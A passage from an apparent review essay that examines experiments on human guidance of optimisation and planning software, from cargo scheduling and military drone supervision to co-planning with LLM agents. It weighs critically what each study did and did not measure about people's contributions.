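There are reasons to let people steer besides getting a better score. *A Case Study in Large-Scale Interactive Optimization* (Chimani, Lesh and colleagues, 2004) describes a potential customer who scheduled a year of cargo flights by hand and had rejected a fully automatic system because it gave too little control. The scheduling experts knew about constraints and preferences that were hard to put into words, let alone into a program.

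The researchers' test case had 69 aircraft, 13 airports and more than 3,600 delivery requests, too many to show in detail on one screen. Users could lose track of which parts of the schedule the search was allowed to change, so the program reworked only the part in view. When a user moved a delivery by hand, the program gave it low mobility so that the next search would repair any conflicts without undoing the move. The program also avoided many changes for a small saving, because the user would have to recheck each one. These features protect the user's contribution, which a benchmark score does not measure.

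Not everyone wants to steer every time. Cortellessa and Cesta (2005), in *Key Issues in Interactive Problem Solving*, let people choose between handing a scheduling problem to the machine and solving it together. The effect of users' expertise on this choice depended on the problem's difficulty. People also asked for explanations more often when the solving failed. Cortellessa and Cesta (2006), in *Evaluating Mixed-Initiative Systems*, shared Kirkpatrick's concern about the lack of proper evaluation. Experiments that assign people to guide a search, such as the Mitsubishi ones, cannot show how many would have chosen to do so.

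Taking part may also change how well people judge the machine. Liu, Marriott and colleagues (2018), in *Increasing User Trust in Optimisation through Feedback and Interaction*, tested this with a program that planned electricians' visits. They built a good solver that returned nearly optimal routes and a deliberately poor one that returned routes 30% worse. In the first of two experiments, some participants saw the solver's interim solutions and their scores as it ran. This increased trust in the poor solver but not in the good one, so people trusted the poor solver more than its routes justified.

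The second experiment added a medium solver, whose routes were 15% worse than the good one's. Some participants could only look at the solution, some could change it by hand, and others could change it and have the solver rework it. Those who could change it matched their trust more closely to the solver's quality. This may be because someone who moves a few visits and immediately finds a shorter route has direct evidence that the solver missed something, while someone who only watches the score improve may be reassured even if it stops far from the optimum.

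*Supporting the Problem-Solving Loop*, a later paper by some of the same researchers (Liu, Dwyer and colleagues), recommends that such tools let users manipulate solutions directly and show them feedback on the solving process. It recommends the feedback because it increases trust, although the earlier experiment had found that increase unwarranted. Progress reports have other uses, such as helping people decide when to stop, but a designer who wants users to catch poor plans should not count greater trust as a benefit in itself.

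These findings make edit counts harder to interpret. A user might move three visits to test the solver, see that the route gets longer each time, undo the changes and accept the original plan. Comparing the draft with the final plan would suggest that the user had simply approved the machine's work, while the full log would show three edits. Neither would show that the user had checked the plan and had good reason to accept it.

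### Faster solvers and learned guidance

The tabu search experiments ran unoptimised code on a 1,000-megahertz PC. If a current machine with better code ran the same search 100 times faster, 70 minutes of unguided search would take 42 seconds, less time than a user might need to study the map. Guided searches would also speed up, and the user would see the result of each idea almost at once, but would need as long as before to think. In 2009, Klau and colleagues listed as an open question whether faster algorithms make human guidance more or less valuable.

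Nobody appears to have repeated the ten-minute comparison with one of today's best routing programs to settle the question. Some of those programs already do part of what the mobilities were for by dividing a large problem into groups of routes, improving each group separately and recombining the results.

Researchers are also training programs to provide the guidance. In *Learning-Guided Simulated Annealing for the Capacitated Vehicle Routing Problem* (2026), Andretti, Cabessa and Strozecki use a learned model to guide simulated annealing, another form of local search. They argue that the standard method wastes effort by exploring neighbouring solutions at random. Scott and colleagues had anticipated something like this, pointing out that beating an unfocused search did not prove that people were better than machines at focusing, because a program might one day set the mobilities using the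 same strategies.

If learned guidance takes over focusing the search, people lose a task at which their advantage had mostly disappeared within two minutes. Learned guidance does not give the program the cargo planners' unwritten preferences, and a program that learns only which moves to try still cannot find a packing that its placement rule excludes.

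## Experiments on levels of automation in missile and drone mission planning

Most of the optimisation experiments compared a human-guided search with one that ran alone. A research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Mary Cummings varied the machine's share of the planning in finer steps, first for people assigning missiles to missions and later for people supervising several drones at once. Cummings, Sylvain Bruni and their colleagues devised their own scheme because none of Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation lets a person and a computer build or modify a solution together.

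### Moderator, generator and decider

The Human-Automation Collaboration Taxonomy divides planning into three roles. The moderator keeps the process moving, for instance by prompting for a decision when time is short. The generator produces workable solutions or parts of them. The decider picks a solution and can veto it. Once one party has used a veto, the other cannot overrule it.

Each role gets a score from 2 (the person fills it alone) to −2 (the machine fills it alone), with 0 for an even balance. If a person plots every point of a route while the computer checks the fuel and warns of restricted areas, the design scores (2, 1, 2) for moderator, generator and decider. The Patriot air-defence system scores (−2, −2, 1) because it works out a single response and gives its operator about 15 seconds to veto it. The older scale places Patriot at level 6, which describes the veto but not who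 came up with the response.

The middle number comes closest of any score in these scales to measuring who originated a plan, but it also covers much else. The taxonomy treats analysing the data and setting constraints as part of generating. It therefore counts the role as shared when a person sets constraints for the machine's search or narrows down a set of plans the machine has proposed, even though the person has not put forward a plan in either case. Like the older levels, the scores describe the software and not what its users do with it.

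### Matching missiles to missions

The group's first test case was a resource-allocation problem in which a planner has to assign missiles aboard several ships to a list of missions. Some constraints are absolute; for example, a missile must have the equipment its mission requires. Others are preferences, such as covering high-priority missions first or using ships that are due back in port soon.

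The researchers built three interfaces. The operator controlled the pace and made the final decision in all three, so only the generator's score differed between them.

| Interface | How the operator builds the plan | Score | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches by hand from tables, while the computer sorts, summarises and flags incompatible pairs | (2, 1, 2) | No significant difference from interface 2 |
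| 2 | Works by hand as in interface 1, or ranks search criteria, has the computer draft a plan and then edits it | (2, 0, 2) | No significant difference from interface 1 |
| 3 | Uses a graphical display and a search with fewer criteria to choose from | (2, −1, 2) | Significantly worse than 1 and 2 |

Twenty US Navy personnel, of the kind who would use such a tool at work, took part. Operators did worse with interface 3 than with interface 1 (p = 0.011) or interface 2 (p = 0.031). Performance with interfaces 1 and 2 did not differ significantly (p = 0.119). The researchers concluded that operators struggled when the machine led in generating solutions.

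That may be right, but interface 3 also replaced the tables of raw data with graphics, so its users had less of the detail they would need to notice a bad match and fix it. The researchers acknowledged that trust and the display's design probably affected the results too. Restricting the search in interface 2 while keeping its tables would have been a cleaner test of the effect of the machine's share.

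The balanced design also did not produce better plans than working mostly by hand, but it took less effort. Clare, Cummings and colleagues note in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that the adjustable search needed significantly fewer steps than the manual method. In *Human-Automation Collaboration in Complex Multivariate Resource Allocation Decision Support Systems*, Cummings and Bruni (2010) compared three collaboration schemes on a range of measures and found that none was clearly dominant. They advised designers to weigh workload against performance.

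### The same task against the clock

In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues tested what happens when operators run short of time, which the Navy study did not examine. They used StrikeView, a version of the matching tool that let users work by hand or run an automatic search. The search satisfied the absolute constraints but usually did not find the best plan, and the experimenters told participants so.

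Eighteen people, mostly MIT students, took part, but software faults spoiled two sessions, so the analysis covered 16. Each participant did the task twice and had five minutes each time. In the high-pressure session, new orders reversed the missions' priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving a minute and a half to replan.

The odds of making more calls to the automatic search were twice as high in the high-pressure session (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance did not differ significantly between the sessions, and neither did the order in which people browsed, selected and matched. Boussemart and colleagues interpret the additional calls as greater reliance on automation under time pressure. But the new orders also required participants to make two plans instead of one, so someone who used the search once per plan would have called it twice without relying on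 it more heavily. A session with new orders and plenty of time would have distinguished between these explanations.

The participants' comments afterwards are more revealing about their own share of the plans. Some had refused to use the search because it was unfamiliar and they expected to do better by hand. Several had been under too much pressure to think of using it after the priorities changed, and realised too late that they should have. An experienced Air Force officer, who was used to planning flights with a computer, accepted the search's plans as good enough.

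The best score in the high-pressure session came from a participant who also considered the machine's plan good enough. After the new orders arrived, this person ran the search and then changed the assignment of just one pair of missiles. Counting edits would show almost no human contribution to this plan. This is only one case, though, and the participants were still learning, since they did significantly better in the first three and a half minutes of whichever session came second.

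### Supervising drones that share out their own work

For the drone experiments, the MIT group and its partners built a simulator called OPS-USERS. One operator supervised four unmanned vehicles, three in the air and one on the water, as they searched for moving targets and tracked those they found. The operator identified each target, gave it a priority, and had to approve any use of weapons.

Operators decided which tasks mattered but could not give orders to individual vehicles. The vehicles divided these tasks among themselves by auction. Each vehicle calculated how much a task would add to the value of its plan and bid that amount, and the task went to the highest bidder. Four vehicles could divide ten tasks in under a second.

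Planning a search path was harder because the computation grows exponentially with the length of the path, so the vehicles planned only four waypoints ahead. A drone could keep searching the area around it while a distant area, where targets were more likely, went unsearched. The operator could correct this by marking the distant area as a search task.

When the planner had a better schedule, a button lit up and a tone sounded. The operator could then compare the new schedule with the current one and accept or reject it. The operator could also drag in a task that the planner had left out. The planner would try to make room for the task, but the task popped back out if the vehicles lacked the time or fuel.

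Operators could steer the schedule by marking areas, edit it by forcing in a task, or approve it unchanged. The software did not let them assign vehicles themselves, so they could not propose a complete schedule of their own.

### How often to ask, and what happens when people ignore the question

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes an experiment with a planner that could usually produce a schedule it scored as better about every ten seconds. The researchers held these schedules back and prompted operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds instead. After about half an hour of training, each of 31 participants flew a ten-minute mission at each interval, in varying order.

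Nine of the 31 participants consistently followed the instruction to look at a new schedule when prompted. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only sometimes, and performed significantly worse.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) reports that rapid replanning could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans of their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

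The experiment does not show that following the prompts caused the better results, because participants chose for themselves whether to do so. Someone quick with a busy screen might both keep up with the prompts and do well for other reasons. The nine who followed the prompts played more video games than average, and none had military experience. Poor performance was also associated with a negative attitude to drones.

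The nine changed about 30% of the proposed schedules, usually slightly, and accepted the rest unchanged.

### The obedient human

To measure the effect of those changes, the researchers needed to know how the vehicles would perform without them. Someone still had to identify the targets, so the researchers had one person play a perfectly obedient operator in 27 missions, nine at each interval. This person opened every new schedule when prompted, accepted it unchanged, and never marked an area to search.

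This comparison is the most direct measure of human intervention in any of the drone experiments. The obedient operator did the parts of the job that only a person could do, so a difference in results should come from the other operators' schedule changes and added search areas. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these two interventions, because the obedient operator did neither.

The nine operators found at least 20% more targets than the obedient one at every prompt interval, and up to 50% more. They also searched up to 30% more of the map when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but the area searched did not differ significantly when prompts came every 120 seconds.

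Much of the change with the interval came from the machine's performance. The obedient operator's vehicles covered more ground as the prompts became less frequent, whereas the nine operators did about as well at 45 seconds as at 120. The vehicles searched when they had no other task, and longer gaps between schedules delayed new tracking tasks, which left more time for searching. Some of what people added at the short intervals therefore made up for replanning too often, and a designer could have got the same extra coverage by lengthening the interval. The extra targets are harder to explain this way, and they suggest that people were better at judging where to look and when to go back.

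In the rest of the mission, intervention made no measurable difference. The planner kept track of known targets between 79% and 99% of the time without help. The operators and the obedient human had almost identical results in dealing with hostile targets (p = 0.974). These tasks followed clear rules or required rapid calculation, and a person had little to correct.

Cummings and colleagues say they left the other 22 operators out of the comparison because these nine had performed significantly better. The result is therefore a fair estimate of what a good operator can add, but not of what an ordinary operator adds.

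### Forty-eight operators and one obedient mission

*Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles* (Clare, 2013) provides a comparison that includes all 48 participants. They were MIT students and researchers with an average age of 23, and only five had served in the military. Each flew two 20-minute missions.

Participants searched an average of 63.0% of the map, compared with 56.2% for the obedient human baseline, a relative gain of 12%. They beat the baseline in 80 of the 96 missions and fell short of it in the other 16. The best participant searched 85.0% of the map.

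An average gain of 12% is far below 50%, although the two figures measure different things. The 12% figure also rests on a less reliable baseline than the earlier study's. Clare had the obedient human fly one mission, under the conditions of a previous experiment, and reused that result here. The vehicles' coverage presumably varies between runs, and a single run cannot show by how much. If 56.2% was low by chance, the true gain is smaller and more than 16 missions fell below the machine's usual performance. Repeating the obedient mission 20 or 30 times would have settled this with little effort.

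Even so, people did not necessarily make a good plan worse in all 16 cases. New instructions every five minutes changed the operator's priorities. An operator who sent vehicles to follow known targets, for example, might cover less of the map but carry out the mission better. A full comparison would score each mission against the orders in force at the time.

The experiment mainly tested whether changing people's trust in the planner would change their results. Some participants read favourable comments about the planner beforehand, others read unfavourable ones, and a control group read none. The favourable comments raised trust, but the three groups covered similar areas. The unfavourable comments did not lower trust significantly below the control group's. Yet operators who had read them flew 11 of the 14 missions in which someone broke the rules of engagement or engaged a friendly target.

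Showing operators a demanding target did not help either. Half of them saw a chart with a high reference line for area covered, and the other half saw a low one. The group with the high line did no better and finished with 30% lower confidence in their own performance. Some had tried to intervene more often, while others felt that things were out of their control.

People who often played computer games were an exception, as they tended to trust the planner too much. Gamers who had read the unfavourable comments performed 10% better than those who had read the favourable ones. This comparison uses only part of a sample of 48, so it needs repeating before anyone bases training on it.

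The heavy use of students could matter. On a trust scale from −28 to 44, the five participants with military experience gave the planner an average score of 0.8 after the experiment, compared with 14.3 for everyone else. With only five people, the difference was marginally significant (p = 0.085). In an earlier experiment with the same simulator, operators who were less satisfied with the planner's schedules marked more search areas. If serving officers are warier of the planner than students are, they may steer it more, but these results don't show whether that would help.

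### Letting operators change what counts as a good plan

An operator who marks a search area changes the planner's tasks but not how it scores a schedule. Clare and colleagues also let some operators adjust the scoring. The planner's objective function had five parts: area covered, completion of operator-set search tasks, tracking, dealing with hostile targets, and fuel economy.

Thirty students and researchers took part, in three groups. One group had a fixed objective function. Another could choose one of the function's five parts as the top priority, and the third could choose any combination. Each selected part had a weight of 1, and most of the others dropped to 0.05, so they had little influence on the plan. Everyone flew one mission with constant orders and another in which the orders changed every five minutes.

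Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment provides no evidence that control over the weights leads to better plans, though with about ten people in each group, it could have missed a modest effect.

Operators who could combine goals answered questions about the state of the mission more accurately than either of the other groups. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest. The improved awareness is valuable because an operator who knows what is going on is more likely to notice a bad schedule. The higher self-ratings are less reassuring because these operators showed no measured gain in performance.

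Choosing a single goal had mixed results. When the orders changed during the mission and the first priority was to find targets, the single-goal group found the most targets in the first five minutes. But the only three operators who engaged a target while the orders forbade it were also in that group.

The single-goal group also changed the objective function more often, 28.3 times per mission compared with 12.4 for operators who could combine goals. Most of the difference probably came from the interface rather than from more steering, because someone who wanted both tracking and fuel economy had to keep switching between them. Several participants complained about this restriction, and even an operator who could combine goals wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

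In *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Clare (2010) used the collaboration taxonomy before the experiment to predict the effects of adjustable weights. The analysis suggested that operators would need fewer mental steps to evaluate a schedule once the planner's weights matched their goals. In some tests during the mission with changing orders, operators with adjustable weights replied to messages faster, which may mean they had attention to spare. But they were busy for about as much of the mission as the others, and did not feel less busy.

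In an earlier study, summarised by Clare and colleagues, Forest and colleagues had six people plan drone missions before take-off and told them to hit valuable targets in as little time as possible. By those two measures, people made the best plans with an interface that did not let them adjust the weights, but they preferred the one that gave them the most control. They said afterwards that they had also considered risk and other factors that the instructions had not asked for. Their plans scored worse on the stated goals partly because the participants were pursuing additional ones, much like the Munich pilots who sent a third drone along an alternative route.

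### When both sides generate options

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) concludes from research of this kind that a person and a computer working as a team are far more powerful than either alone, especially when uncertainty is high. The article cites the drone result that human coaching improved performance by up to 50%, but does not mention that this figure comes from nine of 31 participants.

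If more collaboration were generally better, designs that scored near 0 on the taxonomy should beat those at either end. The Navy personnel's results only half fit this prediction, because the balanced interface did no better than manual matching. The evidence hardest to reconcile with the prediction comes from outside the MIT group.

In 1999, Mica Endsley and David Kaber published an experiment in which 30 people performed a simulated control task at different levels of automation. At each of the ten levels on their scale, the person, the computer or both perform each of four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. The scale therefore distinguishes options that the computer generates alone from those it generates with the person.

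Performance was significantly worse when the person and the computer both generated options than when either generated them alone. While the automation worked normally, people gained most from having the machine carry out the actions. If it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves had more trouble recovering.

Reading the machine's options takes time that a person could spend thinking of their own or acting on those already listed. In a fast-moving task, the lost time may well outweigh the benefit of a longer list. The finding shows that involving a person more in producing options can worsen results, though joint generation might not have this disadvantage in a task that allows hours for planning.

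The drone operators, by contrast, shared the search with the planner but did a different part of it. The planner assigned vehicles and worked out paths up to four waypoints ahead, and the operators directed it to places beyond that range. In tasks where the planner's range was not a limitation, such as tracking, the operators added nothing measurable. This fits Kirkpatrick's requirement that the contributions of person and computer should differ in kind. A direct test would extend the planner's range from four waypoints to 20 and repeat the obedient-human comparison. If the operators' advantage shrank, it would mean that they had mostly been making up for the planner's short range.

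## Experiments on planning with large language models

The drone operators could change a schedule only through the controls that the designers had built. A planner that uses a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, does not have this limit, because it writes plans and accepts changes in ordinary sentences. If the planner's library has no ferry, a traveller can still type "take the ferry". But usually nothing checks that the ferry runs, that it fits the rest of the plan, or that the software carries out that step when the time comes.

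### From a request to a list of steps

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype of the same name, which works in a typical way. A lead agent directs several others, which browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. If the lead agent judges a request unclear, it asks a question. Otherwise it writes a list of steps, each with a title, details and the name of the agent that will do it.

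The user can reword the steps, type a comment or ask for a new plan. The lead agent then updates the plan and shows it again, until the user accepts it. During the work, the agent keeps checking whether the current step is finished and whether the plan needs replacing.

Co-planning means drafting and revising a plan with an AI agent before or while the agent carries it out. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) lists it as one of four kinds of oversight that software developers perform, along with setting limits beforehand, watching the agent work and reviewing the results.

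A small edit to such a plan can matter a great deal. In an example from Mozannar and colleagues, someone wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop and the agent plans to look on Amazon. A user who knows that only Microsoft's own site sells the official charger can send the agent there by changing a word or two. On three of the four sets of test tasks the group used, the median plan had only two steps, so changing one step would change half the plan.

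A formal planner can check a change against its model and reject one that makes the plan impossible. A language model has learned from text which steps usually go together, and it can return a fluent plan that would not work. Some researchers combine the two. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) describes a system in which language models translate a user's questions for a formal planner and explain its answers. The translation was correct for 91 of the 100 questions checked. Users picked 61.7% of their 1,679 questions from a list that the software suggested.

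How reliably does a language model make the change a person asks for? He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They damaged 200 sound plans in known ways to get 1,150 faulty ones, then gave the model an instruction for undoing each fault. They ran the repaired plans for the mathematics problems:

- When the model rewrote the whole plan, the final answer was right 84% of the time.
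- When it saw and rewrote only the faulty part, the figure was 54.5%. For adding a missing step it was 13%.
- When it wrote a list of edits for another program to apply, the figure was 55.3%.

The undamaged plans had all given the right answer, and the instructions described the repair that was needed, so most of the failures probably came from the repair itself. Rewriting everything worked best, but it sometimes altered steps that the instruction had not mentioned. (On average, at least 97% of those steps stayed the same.)

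### Editing plans for everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) is the largest of the user studies. It analysed the results of 248 people recruited online to work with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Each person did six tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and planning a trip to Japan. The banks and airlines were simulated.

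Participants in two of the four groups, 121 people in all, could edit the assistant's plan before it acted by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps. Participants in one of these groups and one of the other two supervised the work action by action. They could approve each action, comment on it, or choose a different one.

Of the 121 participants who could edit, 104 changed at least one of their six plans. They deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times. That averages about one edit for each of the 726 plans, but the study does not report what share of the plans people edited. Some participants asked for a way to drag steps into a new order, which the interface did not offer.

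The next table compares the two groups in which the assistant carried out the plan unsupervised, so they differed only in whether people could edit the plan. He, Demartini and Gadiraju scored the plans from 1 to 5.

| Task | Score of the draft | Average score after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
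| Credit card payment | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
| Television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

Editing helped in the one task where the draft plan could not work. The customer wanted two currency transactions, but the plan put both in one step, and the assistant could perform only one action per step. Participants had to notice this and split the step. Although the tutorial had explained the rule, only about one participant in ten ended up with both transactions.

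In the other five tasks, people who could edit got fewer correct results. When He, Demartini and Gadiraju compared everyone who could edit with everyone who could not, the difference was statistically significant only for the alarm task. But editing significantly lowered the plan scores in four tasks, including all three where the draft had been perfect. The harm from editing may be slightly greater than these results suggest, because the analysis left out four people who each produced more than three low-quality plans.

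Participants also trusted plans that could not work. Among those who could not edit the plans, 80% to 89% said they trusted the currency plan to give a correct outcome, though it never did. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest that the plans' neat, logical layout made them convincing.

Their overall measure of misplaced trust is less persuasive than the currency task, where both the plan and the result were wrong. The measure counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan scored below 5, yet the credit card plan scored 3 and gave the right result 78% of the time. It also counted trust in the Japan plan as correct, although that plan failed 94% of the time when the assistant ran it alone.

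Supervising the assistant's actions helped most with the Japan trip task, where the plan was sound but the assistant tended to pick an itinerary that did not match the request. Correct results rose from 6% to 23% when people could step in, so most of them still missed the mismatch. When people intervened, they more often chose an action themselves (445 times) than gave the assistant a comment (254 times). Across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and supervise the actions got 56% right, which was not significantly different from the 54% the assistant got alone.

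Each task had a reference sequence of actions, and a plan scored lower if its actions did not match. A participant who thought of a different but workable approach could therefore have lowered the score, so these experiments do not measure what participants originated.

### Researchers planning work on their own questions

Open-ended work gives people more room to contribute. In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a GPT-4o agent into a document editor for scientists. The scientist highlights a question in the project notes, and the agent offers a few plans for exploring it. After choosing one, the scientist can reword, add or delete steps and assign each one to themselves or the agent. The agent can run the whole plan or pause after each step, and the scientist can correct its results before it continues.

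Sixteen doctoral and postdoctoral researchers tried Cocoa on questions from their own projects. They also used an ordinary chat window connected to the same agent. Together they completed 86 steps in Cocoa, and the record of their changes is the most detailed in any of these studies:

| Change | Number | Compared with the 86 completed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded a step | 28 | 32.6% |
| Gave a step to the other party | 15 | 17.4% |
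| Added a step | 12 | 14.0% |
| Deleted a step | 4 | 4.7% |

People left most of the agent's steps unchanged. They added fewer than one step each on average, and these additions are the closest measure here of how many ideas people contributed. One researcher added a final step telling the agent to suggest what to do next, which extended the plan but left the next idea to the agent. Others repeated a paper search for the venues they preferred or removed a step about self-driving cars. Feng and colleagues do not report how often anyone replaced the plan's whole approach.

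The changes are harder to credit to the researcher or to Cocoa than they appear in the table. Cocoa replaced later steps 14 times because a researcher's edit had made them incoherent, so one human edit could lead to several machine-written steps. The agent also read the whole document before drafting, so a step that appeared to be its own might have come from a note the researcher wrote the week before. Veloso and Mulvehill's store of old military plans raised the same difficulty.

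The researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than the chat window, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 (p = 0.005). They found the two about equally easy to use, and their ratings of usefulness did not differ significantly. Nobody independently judged the quality of the work. Like the drone operators who could adjust the planner's priorities, the researchers had more control but no measured improvement in results.

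Step-by-step running changed how people spent their time. They spent 34% of the session only reading the agent's output in Cocoa, compared with 54% in the chat window. They spent 15% of the session correcting results or doing steps themselves in Cocoa, and 3% correcting results by chat. Several chose to pause after each step so that an early error would not affect later ones.

In the laboratory, most participants assigned every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and some for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week on real projects and kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions, close reading, experiments and the central research idea. One worked out the broad themes of a literature review, then asked the agent for ways to connect them. Another kept the last step because it contained the project's main innovation, which they did not trust the agent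 to produce.

Feng and colleagues provide the best sign in these studies that people bring in their own approaches when the work is theirs and they have time. However, the seven participants were volunteers who had already tried the system, and Feng and colleagues do not report how many steps the volunteers kept.

### Preferences that the draft lacked

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna appetizer recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. The researchers ran their tests on GPT-4o and o4-mini, both OpenAI models, but did not report which one the participants used.

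Participants often edited the plan before accepting it, usually to add personal preferences; the account cites seven who did so. Ten changed part of a plan while the agent was working, with mixed success. Three were disappointed that the agent did not adopt their changes. One said the agent "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Four others found that it followed the plan faithfully.

Mozannar and colleagues do not report how many plans people edited or how many edits the agent followed. Most of the changes would be hard to call origination. Someone who asks for a different pizza topping adds something the agent could not have known, but the plan is still to order a pizza from the shop named in the task.

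Some participants knowingly let errors through. One noticed that the agent was looking for aquarium prices on an unofficial site, said that this defeated the point, and added, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another saw that the agent had found only five of the six recipes and decided that five was probably enough. Both decisions would look the same in an approval log, although only the second participant had judged the result good enough despite the error.

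A separate test measured how much help from a user improved the agents' results, but a language model played the user. The GPT-4o agents completed 30.3% of 162 difficult research questions alone and 51.9% with the simulated user, which had notes on how to solve each question.

Better planning may explain only a small part of the 21.6-point gain. The simulated user supplied an answer when the agents gave none, which happened on 18% of the questions. The notes often contained the answer. If the simulated user was usually right, its answers could account for most of the gain.

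### When the agent asks first

An agent can also draw out what a person knows by asking questions before it drafts. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) reports a test of this in spreadsheets, where people used either a planning mode or a mode in which the agent started editing without a plan. In the planning mode, participants directly answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions and expressed more requirements before it edited the spreadsheet than in the other mode. They gave 44% of all their requirements in reply to its questions and only 14% after it had made changes. The extra discussion lengthened the average task from 8.8 minutes to 10.4.

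The questions seem to have drawn out more of what people wanted than the plan itself did. They also make it harder to tell what the user contributed. If the agent asks whether a budget should include tax and the user says yes, the user has made a decision about a subject the agent raised. The same is true of the tour planners who chose a lunch because the software had asked about it. A log should therefore separate the requirements people volunteer from those they give only when asked.

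*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, in which the person knows facts missing from the agent's records. An optimising program identifies which of these facts would change the best plan. In 79 sessions with 19 people, 43% of the replies to an incorrect plan left out the fact that would have corrected it.

The same figure was 7% for a simulated user. Tests with simulated users, like the one at Microsoft, may therefore overstate how much an agent would learn from real people. The agents did not compensate by asking good questions. They uncovered between 39% and 52% of the facts that changed the best plan, and between 32% and 41% of similar facts that made no difference.

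Those omissions limit co-planning in a way that has little to do with the editing tools. Being able to edit a plan helps only if the person recognises which of the many things they know is missing from it. The researchers could use an optimising program to find out which fact mattered, but the person looking at the plan had no such help.

### Repairing a plan by hand or by typing

He, Kim and colleagues also compared two versions of an interface for editing plans. They gave 13 people from an industrial research laboratory eight questions, each with a GPT-4o plan that could contain errors. The plan appeared as boxes joined by arrows. In the basic version, participants could change the boxes and arrows by hand or type a comment about the whole plan. In the advanced version, they could also comment on a selected part, or have the model merge several steps or split one.

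The additional tools did not improve the results. By the reported success rates, participants got 37 of 52 answers right with the basic version and 33 of 52 with the advanced one. They made about 30 changes and other operations per task with the basic tools and 45 with the advanced ones, so more editing did not lead to better plans. With only 13 participants, a difference of four answers could easily be due to chance.

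Participants felt that editing the plan by hand matched their intentions best, but typing comments to the model took less effort. One compared asking for a new plan to "rolling a dice" and feared that it would ruin what was already there. In 169 of their 178 typed comments, participants told the model exactly what to do, such as splitting a particular step, and in the other nine they described a problem for it to solve. They mostly used the model to quickly make edits they had already decided on.

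Participants also checked less as the session went on, although they had said they usually verify what a language model tells them. Early on, many recalculated figures or inspected the results of individual steps, but as they tired, they often accepted answers that looked plausible. The sessions lasted between 70 and 171 minutes.

Prompts might help people keep checking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that make people think critically about an AI's plan before relying on it. The prompts changed how people evaluated the output, but using several together may have increased mental effort more than it helped people find basic problems. Asking people to imagine other outcomes seemed poorly suited to a quick review. That is a discouraging sign for origination, since proposing another approach takes at least as much imagination.

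### Measuring a new approach

Plan-Then-Execute, Cocoa, Magentic-UI and the repair study all began with a machine-written draft. None measured how often people introduced an approach that the draft lacked, or asked people to write their own plan before they saw the machine's.

The strategy experiment by Kim, Banks and Shah collected people's own plans first, but it used planners that predate language models. An updated version could give people ten minutes to write a plan, show them a language model's draft, and then record which parts of each plan they kept. Comparing these results with those of a group who saw the draft immediately would show how many human ideas the draft displaces.

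The choice of task also matters, because someone repairing a calculation with one right answer has little reason to propose a different approach. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) describes a more promising design, in which developers use both an assistant built around design decisions and Claude Code, a coding agent that plans before it writes. In one task, they must restrict who can see each paper's information on a website, without being told what the rules should be. The study examines how well developers discover and express such decisions, which is a closer measure of origination than the number of steps they reword.

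### What better drafts change

Newer models write far fewer faulty plans. In a test by He, Kim and colleagues, three OpenAI models each drafted 200 plans for the same questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the model family behind the currency plan, produced 51 faulty plans and another 16 that the software could not read. GPT-4o-mini produced 28 faulty plans, and GPT-5-mini produced only five. Most of the faults were in how the steps passed information to one another, not in the overall logic.

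Several of the older results therefore probably no longer hold. With GPT-3.5-turbo, about a third of the plans that He, Demartini and Gadiraju rated perfect still failed, mostly because the assistant got a detail of an action wrong or produced no valid action. A current agent should make far fewer such mistakes, and it could also handle two transactions in one step. The success rates in the table of everyday tasks are weak evidence of how well today's assistants perform.

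The damage people did to good plans could become more important as models improve. If 195 drafts out of 200 are sound, a person who edits as freely as those participants did has many more chances to spoil a plan than to repair one. But a stronger agent might notice a harmful edit and question it or work around it. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people drafts from an old model and a new one, which none of these studies did.

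A model that writes better drafts still needs the facts that only the user has. According to a finding from November 2026, people left the crucial fact out of 43% of their replies. Since people are the ones omitting it, a more capable model will not fix this unless it also asks better questions.

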